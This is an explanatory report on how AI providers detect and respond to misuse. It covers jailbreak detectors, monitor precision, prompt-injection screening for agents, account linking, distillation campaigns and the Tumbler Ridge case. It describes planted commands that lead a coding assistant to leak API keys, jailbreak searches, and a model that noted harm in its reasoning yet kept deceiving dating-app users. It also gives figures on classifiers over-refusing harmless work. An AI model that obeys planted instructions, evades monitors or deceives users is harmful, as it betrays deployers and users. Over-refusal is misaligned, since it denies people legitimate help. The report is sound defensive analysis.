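New attack methods are a more lasting problem, because developers usually calibrate detectors on known attacks. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a detector to recognise when attackers switch to a new method. It compares the model's activations for the last ten prompts with those for each known method. If no known method explains the prompts at three steps in a row, the detector raises an alarm, and every later prompt goes to stricter review. It found 46% of the new methods, and a variant that used the whole history found 65%. Adding either to an existing filter caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

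These experiments used streams containing only attack prompts. On a real service, attacks are scattered among millions of ordinary requests, so a provider would first have to separate out a suspicious stream.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. These numbers are illustrative, although the false positive rate is close to the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system. On an average day, the monitor would catch nine harmful exchanges, miss one, and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

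| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,990 | 9,999,990 |

The precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9/5,009, or about 0.2%. Nearly all of the monitor's flags are therefore false, even though it classifies about 99.95% of harmless exchanges correctly. For half its flags to be correct, it could raise only nine false ones a day, a false positive rate of about one in a million.

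A monitor's precision depends heavily on how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted, which leaves 4,660 violations in 10 million outputs. The same invented monitor would catch about 4,200 of them, again with about 5,000 false flags, for a precision of 46%. Low precision is mainly a problem for rare and very serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

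A precision of 0.2% may be acceptable for automatic blocking. The system wrongly blocks answers to 5,000 people a day, but that is one exchange in 2,000, and many of those people can rephrase the question. It also stops nine exchanges a day that might have contributed to a catastrophe.

The balance is worse for agents, because a single task may involve hundreds of exchanges. If each had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a harmless task with 200 exchanges would have nearly a 10% chance of being interrupted. In practice, false flags cluster in certain kinds of work, so most agents would be interrupted less often than this and a few much more often. OpenAI warns customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

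Closing an account after one flag would be indefensible at this precision, because the provider would shut out more than 500 innocent users for every offender. Waiting for a second or third flag helps less than it seems to, because a toxicologist who sets off the monitor once will probably do so again. A ban needs other evidence, such as the customer's identity or a pattern that appears only over many exchanges.

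Human reviewers would find one real case in about 560 flags, which is expensive and makes the real one easy to overlook. An automatic second check could reduce the number of flags they review. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, the reviewers would receive about 58 cases a day, eight of them real, but the service would miss two of the ten harmful exchanges instead of one.

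Providers can also move the threshold. A lower one would have stopped the thief in the stolen-key example earlier, but also blocked more legitimate security testers. Anthropic has chosen caution for its strongest models. It says it released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because developing a more precise one would have delayed the model. For Fable 5.1, it kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch.

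### How OpenAI's monitor differs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also describes a two-stage monitor whose first stage uses less compute than its second, but OpenAI's first stage looks for a topic instead of harm. Several fast classifiers, some of which use the model's activations, check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier detects one of these topics, the conversation goes to the second stage. A topic is probably harder to disguise than a harmful purpose, but a topic filter also passes on a good deal of ordinary homework and routine software maintenance, so the second stage has more conversations to check.

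OpenAI's second stage is a language model, called a safety reasoner, that assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the category is high-risk. The limits depend on the user. Vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can get help that the monitor would otherwise block, but the monitor stays on and they still can't get help in the most dangerous categories. For accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, the model refuses more requests and the monitor uses more context.

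In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations while it is writing. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the output, and a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore delays the answer briefly instead of blocking it. OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

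SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the successor model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of the model with different safeguards. An early variant rarely refused the requests in one benchmark of dangerous biology tasks when OpenAI's biological classifiers were switched off, but every variant refused them with the full production safeguards on. In this case the monitor would have made up for a failure in the model's own training, which OpenAI then corrected.

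SecureBio's earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra also show that stricter safeguards can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. According to OpenAI, the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures come from a test set and include refusals by the model itself as well as blocks by the monitor, so they are not comparable with the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic. They do suggest that users who work close to the forbidden area have harmless requests refused much more often than the average user does.

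OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks itself, using automated attackers that could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

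### Screening for planted instructions

All these monitors look for harmful requests and answers, so they are less useful when the user's request is innocent and the attack is in the material that the model reads. Suppose a user asks the coding assistant to correct a date format. The assistant looks up a web page where an attacker has planted a command to send the firm's API keys to an outside address. The software firm, as deployer, can look for the attack at several points.

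Software can scan a page before the model reads it. A small classifier looks for text that seems to give instructions to an AI system, and the software then removes the passage or discards the page. False positives are hard to avoid, because installation guides consist largely of instructions and articles on computer security quote planted instructions as examples. Attackers can also change their wording, and the classifier may miss the new version.

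Alternatively, the firm's software can check each tool call before carrying it out. The wording of the planted command then matters much less, because the software is judging the action. Correcting a date format, for example, doesn't require sending keys anywhere. Simple rules can prevent many such actions, for instance by allowing connections only to approved addresses or by keeping the keys where the assistant cannot read them. Rules work less well for a general assistant, whose users may legitimately want it to contact almost any address.

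A second model can screen cases that rules don't settle. OpenAI says that Auto-review, a feature of its coding tool Codex, uses a second model to assess certain commands that would run outside a restricted working area. The second model blocks the commands it classifies as unsafe, then sends the main model an instruction not to attempt anything similar.

The assistant can also ask the user to confirm before it takes an important step, such as sending a message or buying something. OpenAI tested such a confirmation policy on simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes, such as disclosing data or making unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The policy is an instruction to the model, so a planted command that takes control of the model might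 override it. A deployer is better protected if its own software blocks the action until the user agrees.

Much of the recent progress comes from training the main model to ignore planted commands. In OpenAI's internal tests, 0.21% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, a roughly eighteenfold drop.

An outside test by the security company Gray Swan gave a less reassuring result. It used 1,810 selected attacks from contests held in 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably resists nearly every attempt in most scenarios and is fairly weak in a few, rather than having the same failure rate throughout, which would be about 0.6% per attempt. Testing repeated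 attempts is realistic because an attacker can plant the same command on thousands of pages and needs only one agent to obey. Neither test shows how well a deployer's own scanner would perform.

Some attacks will therefore get past the model. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also run a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for. OpenAI built it mainly to catch the model's own mistakes, but an agent that obeys a planted command may show the same signs, such as transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security staff. It doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, and for some requests through the company's Responses API, it can send an alert but cannot pause the agent.

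This monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. That may be tolerable when the agent changes a file that the firm can restore from a backup. But if the agent has sent an API key to a stranger, pausing the conversation doesn't undo the leak, and the firm has to replace the key.

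## Finding misuse across conversations and accounts

Some misuse gets past every check on single exchanges because each exchange looks ordinary. In April 2026, a China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps that promised human company. Anthropic discovered that Claude was playing about three-quarters of the people in them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting after they used up their quota. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of any role-play or companion app. A reviewer looking at any one of the roughly 2.36 million messages could not have seen the charges or the false advertising. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model mentioned possible harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

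After-the-fact review can find such schemes because it can compare a request with thousands of others, from earlier days and other accounts.

### Choosing what to analyse

The simplest way to choose exchanges for analysis is at random. A random sample fairly represents how people use the service, but small campaigns are easy to miss. If a provider analysed one exchange in a thousand, the dating apps, with nearly 170,000 messages a day, would contribute about 170 a day to the sample, easily enough to stand out. A fraud ring with 500 exchanges a day would contribute one every two days, too few to notice.

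Providers therefore also follow up specific suspicions. When a live classifier flags an account, reviewers can examine everything else that account did that month. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists three other sources of leads: the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information.

Reviewers can also search the activity of a particular type of user. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served weapons development as well as medicine. This kind of search is efficient, but it covers only people the provider already distrusts, so it can't show how common misuse is among everyone else.

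### Summarising and grouping conversations

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a model has to condense them first. An early system that did this was Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. In Clio, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. K-means clustering then sorts the summaries into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, a language model gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups under broader headings.

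Clio protects privacy at several of these steps. The summaries leave out names and other identifying details. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, tells the model to keep private information out of the group descriptions, and has a model check the descriptions before staff see them.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, which is easier than finding misuse because real offenders often disguise what they are doing.

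Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. To remove the network, Anthropic had to trace the group of conversations back to the accounts, so enforcement can't be anonymous in the way that usage statistics can. A minimum group size also hides an offender who works alone.

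In February 2025 Anthropic described a second method, called layered summaries, for monitoring computer use. This feature lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A model summarises each exchange, then combines those summaries into an overview of what the user has been doing. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but an overview showing thousands of such clicks suggests advertising fraud.

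A hypothetical account shows why the layers are necessary. Suppose it produces 5,000 exchanges a day, each 2,000 words long, for a total of 10 million words. Summaries of 40 words each would reduce this to 200,000 words. If the model then condensed every hundred summaries into 200 words, 10,000 words would remain, which a model or a person can read in one go. But each layer can lose details. If each of three layers had a 95% chance of preserving a crucial detail, it would reach the final overview only about 86% of the time. Layered summaries should therefore work better for repeated behaviour than for a single dangerous request, which live screening has a better chance of catching.

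Since then, providers have added tools that examine who is sending requests as well as what they are about. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company has systems that recognise characteristic patterns of behaviour and others that look for coordinated activity across many accounts. Academic researchers have worked on the same problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Brown and colleagues that groups transcripts across accounts and passes suspicious groups on for closer examination. It also describes TwinGate, which compares each new request with earlier ones that seem to have the same aim. Because TwinGate can apply an earlier decision to a new request, it brings some of the benefits of after-the-fact review into live screening.

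### Scoring the groups

To help reviewers decide which groups to examine first, a score has to reflect both how harmful the content is and how unusual the pattern is, for example how many accounts send nearly the same text, how narrow their subjects are and how their behaviour changes over time. The spam network and the dating apps would probably both have scored low on harmful content alone.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI recommended several signals for detecting misuse in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they advise AI companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to flag new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. Most new customers increase their usage gradually,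 while an automated campaign can start at maximum usage.

Changes in an established account, such as the switch to an unfamiliar model in the stolen-key example, can be just as informative. A provider can catch them only if it has kept enough history to know what is normal for that customer.

All these signals can have innocent explanations. A company that moves an existing product to a new provider will also reach full volume on the first day. Thirty students may send the same homework question on the same evening, and thousands of strangers may copy a popular prompt from a website. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large business customers can produce some of the same signals as an organised campaign, so high volume alone doesn't establish misuse.

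### Linking accounts

An organised offender rarely uses just one account. To see the whole operation, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together, using payment details, network addresses, timing and the content of requests. Sun and colleagues distinguish between the error of splitting one offender's activity into separate histories, which may let the provider miss the misuse, and the error of merging unrelated users, which may make harmless requests look harmful.

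In the following invented example, one operator controls accounts A to D and uses them to copy a model's skill at marking written answers. Accounts E and F belong to unrelated businesses. Each account sends 400 requests a day, and the provider opens a case when a group of linked accounts sends more than 1,000 a day.

| Account | Payment card | Network | Active (UTC) | Usual request | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
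| A | 1 | VPN X | 02:00–04:00 | Mark an answer | Operator |
| B | 1 | VPN Y | 02:00–04:00 | Mark an answer | Operator |
| C | 2 | VPN X | 02:00–04:00 | Mark an answer | Operator |
| D | 3 | Provider Z | 02:00–04:00 | Mark an answer | Operator |
| E | 4 | VPN X | 09:00–17:00 | Translate a letter | Translation agency |
| F | 5 | Provider W | 02:00–04:00 | Mark an answer | Tutoring firm in Vancouver |

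A VPN sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses, so accounts A, C and E appear to come from the same place. F is active at the same hours as the operator because those hours are evening in Vancouver. The result depends on how much two accounts must have in common before the provider links them.

| Rule for linking two accounts | Linked group | Requests a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
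| Same card | A, B | 800 | No case; the operator goes unnoticed |
| At least three matching signals | A, B, C | 1,200 | Case opened; D escapes |
| At least two matching signals | A, B, C, D, F | 2,000 | Whole operation found; F wrongly included |
| Any matching signal | All six | 2,400 | E and F wrongly included |

None of these rules finds exactly the right accounts. D and F match the rest of the group in the same two ways, so the provider needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the exact wording of their requests or a call to the tutoring firm.

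Links also form chains. B and C have different cards and networks, but the three-signal rule puts them together because each matches A. On a large service, chains can get out of hand. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million matched by coincidence, there would be 500,000 false links, or an average of one per account. Let c be this average. If the false links are randomly distributed, the share s of accounts that they join into one giant group satisfies

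s = 1 − e^(−cs)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is s = 0, and the false groups remain small compared with the service. When c is 2, s is about 0.8, so doubling the rate of coincidences from 1 to 2 would join about 80% of all accounts into a single meaningless group. These figures are only a rough guide, because real coincidences cluster around offices, universities and popular VPNs. They still suggest giving rare matches, such as the same payment card, much more weight than common ones, and not letting one weak match join two large groups.

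A single account can also contain several people's activity. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller, which was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. The application was one customer's work and took about an hour. If the provider judged the account as a whole, it would attribute the virus research to every customer. The network evidence was more useful, because the account's operator had logged in through addresses shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

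As Sun and colleagues show, work spread over accounts that the provider cannot connect limits this kind of detection.

### Passing a case to an investigator

At this point the provider has a group of accounts and some reasons to suspect them. An investigator reads the conversations, works out what the users were trying to do and how, and considers innocent explanations. The investigator may also be able to identify who is behind the accounts. This takes more evidence than linking the accounts, since a shared payment card can show that two accounts have the same owner without revealing who that is.

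In the cases Anthropic reported in February 2026, some of that evidence came from request metadata, which Anthropic says matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. For MiniMax, another Chinese developer, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people behaving the same way on their own services.

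### Illicit distillation

Moonshot and MiniMax came under suspicion for distillation, training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns that copy another company's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says Chinese developers have gained access through resellers and networks of fraudulent accounts.

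Most requests in such a campaign can be reasonable tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. A student or a consultant could send the same text. The prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability of the model.

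In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report, it accused the same three companies again, along with Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu. Zhipu is called Z.ai outside China, and under that name it helped write the framework for open-weight models described in the first section. Anthropic gives totals for five of the seven companies. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

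| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

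The totals cover very different periods. DeepSeek's is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high.

These figures also depend on how many accounts Anthropic linked. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure is five times as high for a partly overlapping period. Traffic may have grown sharply over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba after June.

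Individual accounts would have been hard to pick out by volume. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six per account per day. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 850 each. That is a lot for a person typing questions but not for a coding agent, which can make hundreds of requests in a single task.

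Other signals were more telling:

- **Content:** Alibaba's software added the same fixed instruction to every request, to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering.
- **Payment and timing:** the accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active in a coordinated way.
- **Testing before mass use:** one company sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique to obtain Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.
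- **Reaction to new models:** when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.
- **Reaction to bans:** when Anthropic banned a set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set.

The last two signals appear only if the provider follows a group over time. Accounts that become busy just as others are banned may well have the same operator. But the second set of accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers. In February, Anthropic described one reseller network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Linking accounts to a reseller is therefore not enough to attribute every request to one company.

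The US agencies' advisory also described requests sent through several routes, including cloud platforms and resellers, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Each provider or platform may then see only a small part of a campaign, so the agencies want companies to share information. They also recommend giving suspected distillers poorer answers without telling them. For a wrongly linked customer like the tutoring firm, this could be worse than a ban, because the firm might never learn that there was anything to appeal.

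Investigating distillation also exposed information from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if they came from their own models. The forwarded text included companies' internal code, working login details and a police-related project in China. Anthropic's report describes several of these customers' projects without naming the customers. Clio's privacy steps are meant to keep such details from staff, but investigators needed them to understand where the traffic came from.

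Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic holds the request metadata. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it has used the cases to argue for US restrictions on chip exports to China. The US advisory names five of the seven companies Anthropic accuses, omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. The advisory gives the accusations some support, but its findings are not fully independent, because the agencies drew partly on AI companies' disclosures.

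China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US advisory the day after its publication. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the ministry's spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones. The ministry had already responded to a separate US accusation against Moonshot in the summer. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The fact that distillation is common doesn't rebut the more specific charge of using fraudulent accounts.

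The companies themselves said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about the February accusations, according to Newswav's *Chinese AI firms accused of illicitly copying Claude model*. In June, Alibaba had not replied to Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Moonshot declined to comment when AFP asked about the US advisory in September, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

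SenseTime's case would have been the hardest to detect from traffic alone. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, so their requests might not have shown the usual signs of distillation. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to run and monitor the training, which may be how Anthropic found out.

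## What companies do when they confirm misuse, and what their cases show

Once investigators are confident that somebody has misused a model, the provider can act against the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) mentions warnings, suspension and termination. Providers can also act on a single request or a stolen key, and alert people outside the company.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
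|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The request is dangerous but the user may be honest | The user can rephrase it or ask another model |
| Limit features | There is some suspicion, but not enough for a ban | Honest users lose the features too |
| Demand identification | The provider can't tell a security tester from a criminal | Offenders can use false or borrowed identities |
| Suspend or ban the account | There is strong evidence of deliberate misuse | The offender can open another account |
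| Revoke a key | A thief is using an honest customer's key | The customer's own software stops working until it has a new key |
| Warn the victim | The logs point to an attack on an identifiable person or organisation | The victim may not believe the warning or may get it too late |
| Tell other companies | The offender probably uses several services | The warning may contain personal data or accuse the wrong person |
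| Go to the police | Somebody may be in danger, or the crime is serious | The police may investigate an innocent person |

Many cases call for several of these responses at once. In the stolen-key example, the provider would revoke the key, call the software firm and warn Shop X. It could not ban the thief, who never had an account.

Refusing is the mildest response. Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO. The proposed research was on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines, and refusing let it avoid deciding whether the applicant was dangerous.

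Identity checks are more useful against casual offenders than against organised ones. OpenAI already vets some security researchers before giving them help that it withholds from others. But the criminal Anthropic calls GTG-50020, who planted instructions in an AI company's test environment, also ran an automated system that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, passed the identity checks and stored the accounts for later use. Those were not AI services, but an AI provider that uses similar checks should expect some offenders to pass them.

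Revoking a stolen key won't stop a thief who can also steal its replacement. Anthropic describes criminals whose malware stayed on the victim's computer and sent them each new login after the victim reset the old one. The provider therefore has to replace the key and also tell the customer that it was probably stolen from one of the customer's own machines.

A ban has a similar weakness, because banned users can open new accounts. When OpenAI acted against scammers in the Cambodian city of Poipet in August 2026, it closed their accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations depends on recognising the same people under new names, which is the account-linking problem again.

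### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total may include accounts banned for reasons other than crime, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In the same six months, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans.

About 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and the overturned bans were 0.12% of all bans. The share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal. If 3.3% of their bans were also wrong, the total would be about 47,000 mistaken bans instead of 1,700. That is probably too high, since an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer with many accounts. But Anthropic judges the appeals against its own decisions and may have rejected some that were justified.

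A private user who is banned by mistake is inconvenienced and may lose saved chats. Banning a small software firm by mistake would shut down its coding assistant for every customer. A detailed explanation would help the firm correct the mistake, but it would also show a real offender which signal to avoid next time. The provider can restrict an established business's account and call the business before closing it, unless the case is too urgent for a call, such as when someone is using the account to break into a hospital's systems.

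### Warning victims and other companies

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that offenders often use different AI models at different steps of an operation, along with websites and social media accounts. Each company therefore sees only part of the operation, which is a good reason for companies to share what they find. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies, where appropriate, in all the cases in its September 2026 report. It also published technical traces of several operations, such as network addresses and chat group identifiers, which other companies can look for in their own logs.

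Such warnings have to be fast. After GTG-50020 found a method that worked against one AI company, it tried the same method on roughly thirty others in about four days. A warning from the first victim within a day or two could have helped most of them, but a public report months later would have come too late.

Some traces also go out of date quickly. Another group in Anthropic's report, GTG-20006, used AI agents to test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognised it, after which a description of the old version would protect nobody. Payment details, habits and choice of targets probably take longer to change, but they are more personal and harder to share lawfully. A warning about a shared VPN address can also lead a second company to ban an innocent customer.

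### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then an educational assistant and five students at her former school. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The Tumbler Ridge school shooter's conversations about gun violence first came to OpenAI's attention in June 2025, when its automated systems flagged them several times, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the Canadian government, adds that employees debated whether to refer the case to Canadian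 police and that the company's leaders decided against it.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police if an account posed an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm. OpenAI concluded that this account did not, according to Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*.

Accounts differ on what the reviewers recommended. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that members of the safety team wanted to tell the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. A complaint covered in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* alleges that two such recommendations were rejected. OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". Both accounts could be partly true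 if different reviewers reached different conclusions. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Despite the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had published her name, according to *OpenAI Bows to Canadian Pressure Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting Failures* (2026). OpenAI then contacted the investigators, as the RCMP confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

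OpenAI found the second account once it had a name, which suggests that the account contained something that identified her. If so, a search for new accounts after the ban might have found it months earlier. Without such a search, the ban may have made things worse in one respect, because OpenAI's reviewers knew about the first account, but any warning signs on the second would have looked like those of a new user.

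### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI in February. AI minister Evan Solomon said afterwards that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", and justice minister Sean Fraser indicated that legislation could follow if the company did not act, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

In a letter to Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it had already changed its rules and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. The new rules take into account that someone planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not answer repeated questions from Global News about when the change had taken effect. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and transparency about its reports to the police.

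CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objected that OpenAI had not explained how it would carry out these promises and argued for enforceable legal duties instead. The case partly supports this objection, because no outside body had a say when OpenAI wrote, applied and later replaced the first rule. The Associated Press story on Anthropic quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raising a broader concern that AI companies make such value judgments for society without democratic oversight.

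### Where the lawsuits stand

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, where it is based. By early September 2026 there were 37 claims, 30 of them new, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new claims, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

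The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages, which would help pay for a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." By then, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims. It argued that they belonged in British Columbia because the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI was in the United States when it decided not to report the account.

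OpenAI had also refused to give the province the chat records. In early December a federal judge ordered the company to release them with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The records should help establish whether the conversations met the old threshold.

On 7 December OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, this time arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, quotes OpenAI's argument that it differs from a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". California courts have recognised such a duty for therapists since the 1970s. OpenAI's new policy goes further than that duty in one respect,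 because it can lead to a police report even when the user has named nobody.

OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If correct, these figures count against the idea that the model simply went along with her. They would also mean that she kept asking, which after-the-fact review is supposed to notice. OpenAI reports that she complained about product updates from autumn 2025, after it had closed her first account, so some of the refusals apparently came from the second.

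### The case against a low threshold

With a lower threshold, the company would have reported this account to the police, but it would also report many people who will never hurt anyone. The op-ed *AI needs clearer standards and transparency, not more police reporting* argues that broader compulsory reporting could undermine privacy.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year that a monitor has flagged for violence, and ten belong to people who will attack somebody.

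| Rule | Accounts referred to the police | Future attackers among them | Other people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Loose | 2,000 | 9 | 1,991 |

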